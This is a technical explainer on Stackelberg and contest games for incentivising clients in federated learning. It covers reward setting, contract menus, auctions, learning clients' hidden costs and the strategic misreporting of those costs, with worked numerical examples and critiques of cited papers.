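Arnosti and Weinberg give a test that does not require a rate. A client takes part only if the percentages by which each cheaper competitor's cost is below its own add up to less than 100. The total is 75 + 50 = 125 for the third client, which stays out, and 50 for the second, which takes part. With three clients, the one with the highest cost stays out if its cost is at least the sum of the other two, a condition that *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) also derives.

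These rules don't depend on the size of the reward. If the server doubles it, the first two clients double their effort, the pay per unit stays at 3, and the third client would still lose money on every unit it supplied. The table shows this for a server that values total effort at 12 × ln(1 + total effort).

| Reward | Effort of clients 1, 2 and 3 | Pay per unit | Server's payoff | Clients' payoffs | Total |
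|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 6.5 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 7.6 | 4, 1, 0 | 12.6 |
| 18 | 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 5.4 | 8, 2, 0 | 15.4 |
| 36 | 8, 4, 0 | 3 | −5.2 | 16, 4, 0 | 14.8 |

The rule can exclude nearly all clients. If 1,000 clients have costs spread evenly between 1 and 5, only the 23 with the lowest costs take part, and the highest cost among them is about 1.09. In simulations with 1,000 phones, Yang and colleagues also found that fewer took part as costs became more varied. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, had already used differences between contestants to explain why so few groups lobby for a given political favour. Bitcoin mining gives some real-world support, since four mining pools produced more than half of all blocks when Arnosti and Weinberg wrote. Pools combine machines from many owners, so this figure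 overstates the concentration, but a report that Arnosti and Weinberg cite attributed over half of the world's mining power to eleven organisations.

### When a larger reward does bring in more clients

The finding that the size of the reward makes no difference depends on the assumption that cost rises linearly with effort. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2015), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Crowdsensing*, acknowledge that their results do not extend easily to other cost functions. If cost grew with the square of effort, as in the earlier games, the first bit of effort would cost almost nothing and every client would take part.

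Clients can also run out of data. The best response in Zhan and colleagues' model caps a client's effort at the number of examples it holds, but their equilibrium formula covers only clients below the cap. Suppose the first two clients in the example hold only 2 units and 1 unit of data. Raising the reward above 9 then draws no more effort from them, so the pay per unit rises, and the third client joins once the reward passes 12.

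The result also changes if clients have a fixed cost, such as the cost of uploading an update. Zhan and colleagues make the cost of communication proportional to the number of examples, but an update is as large as the model however many examples the client trained on. Suppose each upload costs its client 1.5. At a reward of 9, the second client, which gained 1 before, now loses 0.5 and leaves. The first client then has no competitor and can collect 9 for almost no work. The reward would have to exceed 13.5 to keep the second client in. Cao and colleagues subtract a fixed cost from each client's payoff, but a client leaves their game only when its calculated effort falls to zero or below, so some remaining clients could be losing money.

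A fixed cost creates economies of scale, because the cost per example falls as a client processes more. Arnosti and Weinberg show that economies of scale can sharply limit the number of participants. If cost grows with effort to the power 0.9, so that doubling the effort raises the cost by 87%, their result implies that each participant must contribute at least a tenth of the total effort. At most ten clients can then take part, even if a thousand identical ones are available.

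### The server's choice of reward

Suppose the server values a total effort X at λ ln(1 + X), where λ sets how much the model is worth to it. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Since the total effort is R/r, the server's payoff is

λ ln(1 + R/r) − R

The slope, λ/(r + R) − 1, is zero at R = λ − r, which gives

R = λ − (sum of participants' costs) / (n − 1)

If this is negative, the server does best by offering no reward. In the example, λ is 12 and r is 3, so the reward is 9, as in the second row of the table. One client supplies 2 units and gains 4, the other supplies 1 unit and gains 1, and the server gets 12 ln 4 − 9, or about 7.6.

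Yang and colleagues' original game used a different value, λ log(1 + Σ log(1 + t_i)), in which the server gains less and less from each phone as well as from the total, so it prefers effort spread over many phones. With that value and the same three clients, the best reward would be about 4.8 instead of 9. The first client would still do two thirds of the work and the third client none of it, because the server's value does not enter the clients' payoffs. In their 2015 paper, Yang and colleagues extend the result to any value that rises with effort at a strictly decreasing rate. The server can only change R in this game, so it cannot bring in the third client even if it values that client's data highly.

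The calculation also assumes that people or their software will find the equilibrium. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports that people in contest experiments usually spend more than the theory predicts, by a median of 72%. If the two working clients exceeded their equilibrium effort by that much, the total effort would be 5.16 and the server's payoff would rise from 7.6 to about 12.8. The second client would lose 0.44. Clients that lose money are unlikely to come back, so the server might benefit only once.

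### Why the total payoff is too low

The server and clients together gain about 12.6, but they could gain up to 18.8 if the first client, which has the lowest cost, did all the work. It would continue until another unit was worth no more than its cost of 1. This happens at 11 units, which are worth 12 ln 12 = 29.8 to the server and cost 11 to supply.

The contest loses 6.2 of this. The second client supplies one unit that the first could have supplied at half the cost, which accounts for only 1 of the 6.2. The other 5.2 is lost because the clients supply 3 units instead of 11. The server in effect pays 3 per unit of effort, three times the first client's cost, so it stops buying when another unit is worth 3 to it. Buying 11 units at that rate would take a reward of 33, more than the units are worth.

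More competition reduces the loss. If a fourth client with a cost of 1 were available, the pay per unit would fall to 2 and the second client would drop out. The server would offer 10 and get 5 units. Its payoff would rise to 11.5 and the total to 16.5.

A server that knew the costs could avoid the loss by offering the first client slightly more than 11 for exactly 11 units, but it might still prefer the contest. In *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026) study how blockchain systems buy computing work. They also measure efficiency against giving all the work to the cheapest supplier, but they warn that a sole supplier can later charge monopoly prices and that the buyer has nobody else if it fails. Another advantage they see in contests is that they are hard to cheat with false identities. In the game here, a client that posed as two would receive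 the same total share for the same total effort.

In Garimidi and colleagues' contest, a larger reward spreads the work more evenly among the suppliers. The amount of work is fixed, so differences in cost matter less as the reward grows. In the federated game, a larger reward leads each participant to do more work, which increases the cost differences in proportion, so the shares stay the same.

### The accuracy curve

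The logarithm in the server's payoff is a guess about how a model improves with more data. Zhan and colleagues checked it by training models on different numbers of MNIST's handwritten digits, up to 60,000, and measuring their accuracy on test images. They fitted the curve

accuracy = 0.04308 × ln(1 + 138,300 × number of images)

This gives an accuracy of about 81% for 1,000 images, 91% for 10,000 and 98% for 60,000. Each doubling of the data adds about 3 percentage points. The curve is useful only over the range they measured. It predicts 51% accuracy after a single image, when such a model could hardly do better than guessing among ten digits, and more than 100% accuracy beyond about 87,000 images.

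With this curve the best reward is 0.04308λ − r/138,300, where λ is now the value of perfect accuracy. The second term is tiny, so the server should spend about 4.3% of λ almost regardless of what the clients' effort costs. For example, if perfect accuracy is worth $10,000 and the pay per image is 1 cent, the server should offer $431, which buys about 43,000 images and gives 97% accuracy. If the pay per image doubles, it should still offer $431, which then buys half as many images and gives 94% accuracy.

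In their simulations, Zhan and colleagues set the server's benefit to 10 ln(1 + X) instead of using the fitted curve. Software agents learned the game by trial and error, without being told one another's costs. With two clients whose unit costs were 1.5 and 4, the reward settled at about 4.5. When the first client's cost rose to 3.5, the reward fell to 2.5. Both rewards agree with the formula above, which gives 10 − 5.5 and 10 − 7.5. Going from two clients to ten raised the server's payoff from 3.2 to 7.2 and cut the average client's payoff by 94.8%. The formula gives almost exactly these numbers for identical clients with a cost of 2, the average of the range from which Zhan and colleagues drew the costs. The simulations are good evidence that the agents found the equilibrium, but weak evidence about whether such a reward would produce an accurate model, because the server's benefit was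 calculated from 10 ln(1 + X) and not measured by training a model.

### When clients' data differ

For accuracy to depend only on the total number of images, images from different clients must be equally useful. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume that all clients' data are of equal quality and are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each client's examples are like random draws from one common pool. This assumption also justifies paying clients by the number of examples, provided that they train on as many as they report.

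Under this assumption, the server loses nothing by excluding expensive clients. If the assumption is false, the server can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose the third client held all the images of the digit 7. It would stay out because of its cost, and the model would misread every 7, about a tenth of the test images. The fitted curve would still predict 98% accuracy from 60,000 images of the other digits. In Luo and colleagues' game, by contrast, the server makes sure that every client joins at least occasionally.

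In a contest, the server can do this by giving each client its own prize. Each client would receive its prize multiplied by its share of the total effort. Díaz-García and colleagues show that participation then depends on each client's cost divided by its prize. For example, if two clients with costs of 1 and 2 each have a prize of 9, a third client with a cost of 4 joins once its own prize exceeds 12, because 4/12 equals 1/9 + 2/9.

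Unequal prizes can benefit the server even if all the data are alike. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator that sets prizes for its own contestants when they compete with outsiders, and they prove that its best prizes are proportional to the square roots of the contestants' costs. In the example, the same rule minimizes the server's pay per unit. With prizes of about 7.45, 10.54 and 14.90, all three clients work, and the third does 9% of the total. The server pays 9.26 for 3.38 units, or 2.74 per unit instead of 3, and its payoff rises from 7.6 to 8.5.

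The server gains because the larger prizes make the two weaker clients compete harder against the first client, whose payoff falls from 4 to 2.2. The total payoff also falls, from 12.6 to 12.2, because some of the work moves to clients with higher costs. The server must know each client's cost to set these prizes, whereas it needs only the sum of the participants' costs to set a common reward. These prizes also give the lowest-cost client a reason to pretend its cost is high.

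## What if the server does not know the clients' costs?

In every game so far, the players have had complete information, meaning that each knows the others' costs and payoffs. In practice, a server knows little about a phone's battery or how much a hospital values its patients' privacy, and clients may gain by misreporting their costs. The server can offer a set of contracts designed so that clients with different costs choose different ones, hold an auction, or learn clients' costs from their responses over many rounds. Learning requires the least prior knowledge, but a client that understands how the server learns can exploit the method.

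### Where the costs enter

Backward induction begins with the client's best response, which depends on its cost. Suppose that cost is ke², where only the client knows k. At a price p per unit it supplies e = p/(2k). In the first example each unit of effort was worth 8 to the server, and the best price was 4 whatever k was. That was a special case. Extra effort is usually worth less and less, so suppose now that the server values effort at 8e − 2e². To get an effort of e it must offer p = 2ke, which leaves it with

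8e − 2e² − 2ke²

The server's payoff is largest when the client's effort is e = 2/(1 + k). The best price is then 4k/(1 + k), which does depend on k, and the server's payoff is 8/(1 + k). If k is 1, the price is 2, the effort is 1, the server gets 4 and the client gets 1. If k is 2, the best price rises to about 2.67.

A wrong guess reduces the server's payoff fairly little. Offering 2 to a client whose k is 2 gives the server a payoff of 2.5 instead of 2.67, and offering 2.67 to a client whose k is 1 gives it 3.56 instead of 4. If the server thinks the two kinds of client are equally common, its best single price is 2.18, which gives it an average payoff of 3.27. Game theorists call each possible kind of client a type. A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best single commitment against a known mix of types, together with the types' responses.

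The server also needs the clients' costs to set Luo and colleagues' prices or the best reward in the contest.

### A menu of contracts

The server can offer several contracts instead of one price and let each client pick. Each contract states an amount of effort and a lump sum for it, and the server designs one for each type of client. The contract for the low-cost client (k = 1) pays A for an effort of a, and the contract for the high-cost client (k = 2) pays B for an effort of b.

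Individual rationality requires that each client does at least as well with its own contract as by staying away:

A − a² ≥ 0

B − 2b² ≥ 0

Incentive compatibility requires that each client does at least as well with its own contract as with the other one:

A − a² ≥ B − b²

B − 2b² ≥ A − 2a²

A server that knew each client's type could ignore the last two constraints. It would ask the low-cost client for 1.33 units, pay 1.78 and keep 5.33, and it would ask the high-cost client for 1 unit, pay 2 and keep 4. If it let every client choose between these contracts, the low-cost client would take the high-cost client's contract, which pays 2 for a unit that costs it only 1. The server would then keep 4 from every client.

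To find the best menu, start with the high-cost client, which needs only to break even, so B = 2b². The low-cost client could take this contract and gain b², because the work costs it half as much. Its own contract must therefore leave it the same gain, so A = a² + b². The other two constraints then hold as long as a is at least b. If the types are equally common, the server's average payoff is

½(8a − 3a² − b²) + ½(8b − 4b²)

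which is largest at a = 1.33 and b = 0.8.

| Client | Effort | Payment | Server's payoff | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 1.33 | 2.42 | 4.69 | 0.64 |
| High-cost | 0.80 | 1.28 | 3.84 | 0 |

The low-cost client earns its 0.64 only because the server cannot observe its cost, so economists call this amount an information rent. The server asks the high-cost client for 0.8 units instead of 1 because a smaller contract is less tempting to the low-cost client. If nine clients in ten had low costs, the server would cut that contract to 0.31 units.

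The server earns 4.27 on average with the menu, compared with 3.27 with the best single price. The menu's average is also higher than the 3.33 the server would earn if it knew every client's cost and offered each its own price per unit, because the server loses less with lump sums than with unit prices. But the menu is more fragile. The high-cost client only breaks even, so it will not take part if the server has overlooked even a small cost of participating.

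*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a menu of this kind as the general remedy for followers that hide their type. The best incentive-compatible menu never does worse than the best single commitment, since the leader can put the same commitment in every option. Finding that menu can be very hard when there are many types, but it becomes tractable if the leader may attach a lottery over outcomes to each option instead of a single outcome.

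### Making clients bid

To design the menu, the server has to know which costs are possible and how common each is, but it can run an auction without this information. Suppose the server wants 3 units of effort in total, and the three clients from the contest have costs of 1, 2 and 4 per unit. Each client bids a price per unit, and the server gives the whole job to the lowest bidder at the second-lowest price. If all three bid their true costs, the first client does the job and receives 2 per unit, or 6 in total. The server paid 9 for the same 3 units in the contest, so its payoff rises from 7.6 to 10.6.

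The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 why honest bidding is best under such a rule. A client's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid. If the first client bid above 2, it would lose the job and its gain of 3. If the second client bid below 1, it would win and receive 1 for each unit that costs it 2. If the winner were instead paid its own bid, the first client would try to guess the second client's cost and bid just below it.

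The server still leads this game because it commits to the auction's rules before anyone bids. It needs that commitment because, after seeing a bid of 1, it would prefer to pay only 1. Even if it follows the rules in one round, it could refuse to pay much more than 1 in the next, and a client that expects this has a reason to bid higher from the start. The clients could also collude. The second client loses nothing by bidding just under 4, which almost doubles the first client's income, and the two could share the extra income.

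Giving the whole job to one client also means the model is trained on only that client's data. An auction can have several winners, and Yang and colleagues designed one for phone sensing in which phone owners do best by bidding their true costs. But choosing winners only by their bids favours cheap data over unusual data.

### Learning from repeated play

A server that trains for many rounds could infer the clients' costs from how they respond to its prices. If it offers a price of 2 and the client supplies 0.5 units of effort, then k must be 2, because k = p/(2e). One round is enough if the client gives its best response and the server sees its effort exactly. When several clients compete and there is no formula to invert, researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in each state.

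In Zhan and colleagues' version of the contest, the server's state records the total payment it offered and the amount of data each client used in each of the last five rounds. Its action is the next payment, and its reward is its payoff in that round. Each client has its own learning software. A client's state is the current payment and the other clients' recent choices, its action is the amount of data it uses, and its reward is its share of the payment minus its cost.

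Each player uses two neural networks, an actor that turns the state into an action and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. If an action earns more than the critic's estimate, training makes similar actions more likely. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each adjustment so that a few lucky results do not change the actor's behaviour too much. For each payment the server tries, the clients' software plays the contest repeatedly in a simulator until it settles into a Nash equilibrium. The server then receives its reward and tries another payment.

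In the simulations described earlier, where the payments settled at the equilibrium, the server also earned more than it did with random payments or with a rule based on the best payment so far. But although Zhan and colleagues motivate the scheme by saying that clients keep their decisions private, each client's state includes what the others did. Whoever runs the simulator also needs the clients' supposedly hidden costs to calculate their payoffs, unless each client calculates its own reward.

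A successor, *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to industrial sensors and machines. The server sets a reward rate r for each client, and the client chooses θ, the time between updates of its data. The client receives r × ln(1/θ) and bears a cost of σ/θ, where σ is hidden from the server, so its best response is θ = σ/r. At the same reward rate, a client with twice the σ updates its data half as often. The server's payoff combines the amount of data, its freshness and the delay in answering requests, minus the payments.

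The server's software chooses the next reward rate, up to a fixed maximum, based on its own past rates and the clients' past update periods. Each client's software chooses its next update period based on past reward rates and the other clients' past periods. Each learns from the payoff it receives. Li and colleagues simulated 5 to 25 clients on MNIST, and the learned rates came closer to the calculated equilibrium than those of three other learning methods. With the smallest budget, the server's payoff was highest with 15 clients. They report a payoff at least 23.7% higher than under existing schemes with the same budget, with no loss of accuracy.

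In their payment formula, however, the logarithm of 1/θ is negative whenever the update period θ is greater than 1, and the simulation's settings, together with a condition in the analysis, keep every period above 1. Taken literally, the formula would make clients pay the server as well as bear their own costs, so they would do better to stay out. Li and colleagues limit the update period but do not impose individual rationality, so their game does not rule this out.

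In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the payment also stays fixed while the clients learn how to respond to it, so the clients' software cannot learn that working less now might change the server's later offers.

### Pretending to have a higher cost

In the earlier example, the server values effort at 8e − 2e² and the client's true cost is e². Suppose the server starts with a price of 2, works out k from the client's effort, and then offers the best price for that k. An honest client supplies 1 unit, so the price stays at 2, and the server gets a payoff of 4 and the client gets 1.

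Now suppose that the client always behaves as if its cost were 2e². At a price of 2 it supplies 0.5 units. The server concludes that k is 2 and raises the price to 2.67, at which the client supplies 0.67 units. The server's payoff falls to 2.67. The client receives 2.67 × 0.67 = 1.78 for work that really costs it 0.44, so its payoff rises to 1.33.

If the client imitates a cost of ke², the server offers 4k/(1 + k) and the client supplies 2/(1 + k). The client's true payoff is therefore

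(8k − 4)/(1 + k)²

The slope of this expression is (16 − 8k)/(1 + k)³, which is positive when k is below 2 and negative above 2. Imitating 2e² is therefore the best choice among all costs of the form ke². A larger exaggeration would raise the price further, but the client would sell too little effort.

| Cost the client imitates | Price | Effort | Server's payoff | Client's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
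| e² (honest) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.5e² | 2.40 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 1.28 | 4.48 |
| 2e² | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| 3e² | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

The client gains 0.33 and the server loses 1.33, because exaggerating the cost also reduces the amount of useful work. In the first example the client would gain nothing by exaggerating, since the best price there did not depend on k.

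To keep up the pretence, the client must accept a lower payoff in the current round. At a price of 2.67, it would earn most in that round by supplying 1.33 units, for a payoff of 1.78. But the server would then discover the true cost and cut the price to 2. Compared with pretending, the client would gain 0.44 once and lose 0.33 in every later round, so it keeps up the pretence if it cares enough about those rounds.

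### How far the pretence can go

Gan and colleagues call this behaviour imitative follower deception and illustrate it with a poacher. A ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and the poacher attacks one. Depending on black-market prices, the poacher is either type A, who values the first area far more than the second, or type B, who values both equally. Against a known type A, the ranger patrols the first area three quarters of the time, and the poacher's expected payoff is 0. Against a known type B, the ranger splits the patrols equally. A type A poacher who behaves like type B therefore faces the equal split and has an expected payoff of 1. If the types are equally likely, this deception cuts the ranger's average payoff from 0.25 to 0.

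The ranger can remedy this by patrolling the first area very slightly more than half the time when the attacker appears to be type B. A real type B then attacks the second area, and type A would have to attack there too to keep up the disguise, even though it expects to lose. The ranger does slightly worse against type B, but the average payoff recovers to 0.2475. Similarly, the server in the contract menu example asks too little of the high-cost client so that the low-cost client has no reason to pose as one.

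Deception may do less harm in typical games. In games that Gan and colleagues generated at random, a leader who believed a deceptive follower usually earned nearly as much as one facing an honest follower, partly because the deceiver's choices sometimes happened to help the leader. The leader's losses grew with the number of types the follower could imitate.

In those games the follower chooses from a fixed list of types. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower imitate any payoffs. They prove that, in games with finitely many actions, the follower can then bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. Suitable false payoffs are also easy to compute.

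The same reasoning gives the client in the example much more than 1.33. The server can guarantee itself only 0, since the client might refuse to work at any price. Suppose the client refuses every price below 5.2 and supplies 1.33 units at 5.2 or above. The server's best choice is then to offer 5.2, which gives the server a payoff of about 0.18 and the client about 5.16, nearly all of the 5.33 that the two could gain together. The client's behaviour does not look suspicious, because a client with a small dataset and a cost of 5.2 per unit would behave the same way.

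If the server knew the client's cost, it could tell that this refusal was an empty threat and ignore it, as it could with the earlier client's threat not to work for less than 7 a unit. Without knowing the cost, the server can't use backward induction to rule out such threats.

The client is now in effect the leader, because it sticks to a rule and the server adapts to it. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), if a player repeats a fixed strategy against a learner that does well by a standard long-run test, the learner ends up playing its best response, so the first player can obtain the leader's payoff. A learning algorithm is manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can persistently get even more than the leader's payoff. This applies to any player that learns, so a server could also exploit clients whose software learns how to respond to its payments.

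### When learning still pays

A server could keep its price fixed instead of trying to learn the clients' costs from their behavior. Low-cost clients would then have no reason to pretend that their costs are high. If low-cost and high-cost clients are equally common, a server with a fixed price of 2.18 earns 3.27 per client on average. It would earn 3.33 if it knew every client's cost. A server that learns earns 2.67 per client if all the clients behave like high-cost ones. In this example, the server can gain 0.06 per round from learning but lose 0.6 if the clients deceive it.

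*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case of a seller who deals repeatedly with one buyer whose valuation of the good is fixed but hidden. If the buyer is strategic and as patient as the seller, no policy of adjusting prices earns more than repeating the best single price. Albert and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem. For example, if the buyer is equally likely to value the good at 8, 35 or 96, the seller does best by charging 96 every time, which earns 32 per round on average.

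They also show that this result is unusual. If the seller in the example can charge only 22, 40 or 61, or choose randomly among these prices, it earns at most 23.3 per round with a policy that never changes. Over two rounds, it can earn an average of 26.2 per round by charging 61 first and, if the buyer refuses, choosing randomly among prices that average 35. The buyer who values the good at 96 does not hold out for the lower price, because buying twice at 61 gains it 70, while waiting and buying once at 35 gains it only 61. In games with randomly generated follower payoffs, Albert and colleagues prove that the probability that learning helps the leader approaches one as the number of follower types grows.

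The proof uses a policy that makes pretending unprofitable. The leader repeats its best single commitment, watches how the follower responds, and waits until the last round to use what it has learned. The same policy works for the server. Suppose it offers a price of 2.18 for three rounds and promises that in a fourth it will offer 2.67 to any client that has behaved like a high-cost client in all three, and 2 to the others. A low-cost client would lose 0.89 over the first three rounds by pretending and gain only 0.78 in the fourth. It therefore behaves honestly, and the server earns 3.33 instead of 3.27 in the last round.

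The server has to commit to waiting until the end to use the information. If it could cut the price as soon as a client revealed low costs, clients would work less from the beginning to avoid the cut. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it also gives clients a reason to overbid in repeated auctions.

Clients that care less about the future than the server does are easier to learn from. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) relies on this difference. The follower values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is below 1, perhaps because the follower may not be there next time. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the leader waits D rounds before using what it observes, the follower will never give up more than γ^D/(1 − γ) in one round to mislead the leader. With γ = 0.9 and D = 50, the limit is about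 0.05.

In the example, suppose the client's γ is 0.9 and the server bases each price on the effort it saw D rounds earlier, starting from a price of 2. A client that always imitates a cost of 2e² earns 0.75 per round instead of 1 until the price rises, and 1.33 afterwards. This is profitable overall only if the delay is eight rounds or fewer. With a nine-round delay, the client could still gain about 5% by always imitating a cost of 1.3e². Slight exaggerations are profitable at any delay because a small reduction in effort barely lowers the client's payoff. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore combine the delay with learning methods that tolerate small errors in the follower's responses.

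A phone that joins one round and may never return has little reason to give up anything now for a better price later. The server could also learn from thousands of phones at once, so no single phone would affect the price much. A hospital that trains with the same five others for years has a much stronger reason to pretend its costs are higher than they are, and the server has few others to compare it with.

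*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) measures how the leader's loss depends on the amount of manipulation. The players' payoffs are quadratic, as in the example, and the leader sees the follower's actions with random noise. A budget limits the sum of the follower's squared deviations from its honest best responses. With no manipulation, the leader's worst-case loss over T rounds, compared with knowing the follower's type, grows only as fast as the logarithm of T, because its estimates keep improving. With manipulation, the loss grows in proportion to the budget, until it is proportional to T. No learning rule based on past actions can improve on this rate, and a simple averaging rule achieves it without knowing the budget.

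The proof uses imitation again. If the leader could distinguish two similar types accurately, one of them would gain by copying the other, so the leader cannot do well against both. A client that imitates the cost 2e² deviates by the same amount in every round, which corresponds to a budget that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In that case, observing more rounds does not help the server.

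A small amount of manipulation can even help the leader if its learning rule is poor. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, a crude rule estimates the follower's type at only 46% of its true value on average. The follower wants the leader to overestimate its type, so with a small manipulation budget it pushes the estimate up, slightly closer to the truth. With a larger budget, the direct harm from the follower's distorted actions outweighs the benefit of the better estimate, and the leader is worse off.

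## What else can the server set and clients choose, and what have experiments shown?

In the games described so far, the server has set a price, a total reward or a menu of contracts, and each client has chosen how much to work. Backward induction also works when the server controls something else, such as a client's influence on the model, and when the clients move first. These changes affect who gets most of the gain and whether the server needs any money.

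### When the clients name their price

In *Joint Service Pricing and Cooperative Relay Communication for Federated Learning* (2018), Feng, Niyato and colleagues make the devices the leaders and the server the follower, arguing that sellers usually decide before buyers. Each device sets a price per unit of its training data, and the server then decides how much to buy from each.

Letting the client set the price changes bargaining power. In the example where the server values effort at 8e − 2e² and the client's cost is e², the server buys effort until another unit is worth no more than the client's price p, which happens when 8 − 4e = p. The client can therefore sell e units at 8 − 4e each. Its payoff is 8e − 5e², which is largest at e = 0.8.

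| Who leads | Price | Effort | Server's payoff | Client's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Client | 4.80 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 3.20 | 4.48 |

Whoever leads gets most of the gain. In Feng and colleagues' model every client has this advantage, because the server values each device's data separately, at a − b × exp(−cs) for s units. It buys until the marginal value, bc × exp(−cs), equals the price q, so

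s = (1/c) × ln(bc/q)

This formula does not include the other devices' prices, so a device that raises its price sells less but never loses a sale to a cheaper device. If its processing costs are negligible, its best price is about 37% of bc, the value of the first unit, and it collects 58% of what its data are worth to the server.

This advantage disappears if one client's data can replace another's. In an example with the same three clients, whose costs are 1, 2 and 4 per unit, the server values total effort X at 12 ln(1 + X). If the first client posted a price of 3, the second could undercut it, so the first has to post just under 2. The server, as follower, then buys 5 units and gets a payoff of about 11.5, compared with 7.6 when it led a contest among these clients.

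Feng and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for nine devices with random costs and positions. They did not train a model or compare the result with another scheme. Their devices could also save energy by sending updates through one another, and the relaying device averaged the updates it received into its own. A relay must still be training when the others' updates arrive, so a device that sells a lot of data is well suited to relaying. At the equilibrium, the device with the lowest price sold the most data and relayed for two neighbours.

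Another relay charged the highest price. The random values drawn for it make the first unit of its data worth more than any other device's, which is enough to explain the price. Feng and colleagues instead attribute the price to the extra information in the relay's combined update, but the server's payoff contains no reward for combined updates.

### Paying with influence

Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*, propose a scheme called FLamma that involves no money. In each round the server sets a decay factor γ between 0 and 1, and client i chooses τ_i, the number of passes it makes over its data. The client's payoff is

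γω_iτ_i − c_iτ_i²

where ω_i is 1 minus the relative distance between the client's model and the shared one. This is the first example again, with γω_i in place of the price, so the client's best response is τ_i = γω_i/(2c_i).

The server's payoff in round t is the sum of γ(ω_i + τ_i) over the clients, minus tγ². Let W be the sum of the ω_i and V the sum of the ω_i/c_i. Substituting the clients' responses gives

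γW + γ²V/2 − tγ²

and setting the slope to zero gives γ = W/(2t − V).

The server's payoff is concave in γ only when t is greater than V/2, because its second derivative is V − 2t. Javaherian and colleagues state that it is always concave, so that this solution is a maximum. Before that round the payoff rises with γ, and the server's best choice is the upper limit of 1. Suppose ten clients have ω = 0.8 and c = 0.1, so W is 8 and V is 80. The formula would give a negative γ in round 10. The correct choice is 1 until round 44, then 0.4 in round 50 and 0.07 in round 100. Each client makes 4 passes at first, 1.6 in round 50 and about a quarter of a pass in round 100.

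The decline happens because the cost tγ² is assumed to grow with the round number. Javaherian and colleagues intend it to reduce the influence of the strongest contributors over time. But every client has the same γ, so the ratio between two clients' passes stays the same unless one or both reach a minimum. The game also assumes that clients value influence for its own sake, since they receive neither money nor a better model for extra passes.

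Javaherian and colleagues simulated the server and clients on one machine, using the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared FLamma with federated averaging, two variants of it designed for uneven data, and a scheme that favours clients whose updates improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with each client holding only a few classes of image, FLamma reached 56% accuracy, compared with 40% for the best alternative and 22% for federated averaging. Accuracy also varied less between clients, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 40 under federated averaging.

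These results are weak evidence about the game because, in the described set-up, clients train for ten local iterations instead of choosing a number. Any advantage would then come from how the server selects clients and shrinks their training steps. The figures also need an independent check, because the reported 98.8% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST came from a small network designed in the 1990s, and much larger networks usually score lower on that dataset.

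### Keeping clients who might leave

Influence is a more plausible reward when it gives a client a model that suits its own data. In Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues' *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026), each client tests the shared model and its own model on data it has held back, and takes part only if the shared model is more accurate. Each client tells the server how its accuracy would vary with its weight in the average, and the lowest accuracy it would accept. The server looks for weights that satisfy as many clients as possible. The weights sum to 1, so raising one client's weight leaves less for the others.

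With CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among clients, ordinary federated averaging kept only 11% of clients per round and reached 17% accuracy. The first shared model was worse than many clients' own, so those clients left, and the next model, with fewer contributors, was even worse. The adjusted weights kept 53% of clients and reached 67% accuracy. Much of this advantage came from keeping clients in the early rounds. When Yashwanth and colleagues made every client take part for the first five rounds, federated averaging reached 48%.

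Their server calculates several sets of weights and uses a random mixture of them. With five sets instead of one, participation rose from 29% to 53% and accuracy from 63.8% to 66.9%. But the server combines the updates using the mixture's average, which is a single set of weights, so a perfect search for one set could have found it. The mixture probably helps by adding a safety margin. The server requires a client's average accuracy across the sets to exceed the client's minimum, and when accuracy rises more and more slowly as weight increases, the client's accuracy at the average weight is higher than that average.

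Yashwanth and colleagues assume that clients report truthfully. A client could draw the model towards its own data by overstating its minimum, much as a client gained earlier by exaggerating its cost.

### Paying for data and privacy together

In *FEDBUD*, the server announces a total payment R for each round, and each client chooses two things: the number of examples B and a privacy budget ε. The client adds random noise to its update, in proportion to 1/(Bε), so a larger budget means less noise and less privacy. Its share of the payment is log(Bε) divided by φ, the sum of the same quantity over all clients. Its payoff is

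(R/φ) × log(Bε) − αB² − βε²

where α and β are its costs for computing and for privacy risk.

A client cannot see the others' choices, so it works with an estimate of φ, which the algorithm recalculates until it matches the choices it leads to. Treating φ as fixed, the client's best responses are

B = √(R/(2φα))  and  ε = √(R/(2φβ))

A client with four times the privacy cost chooses half the privacy budget. A client that ignores its own effect on φ overestimates the reward for extra effort, but only by about 1% when there are 100 similar clients.

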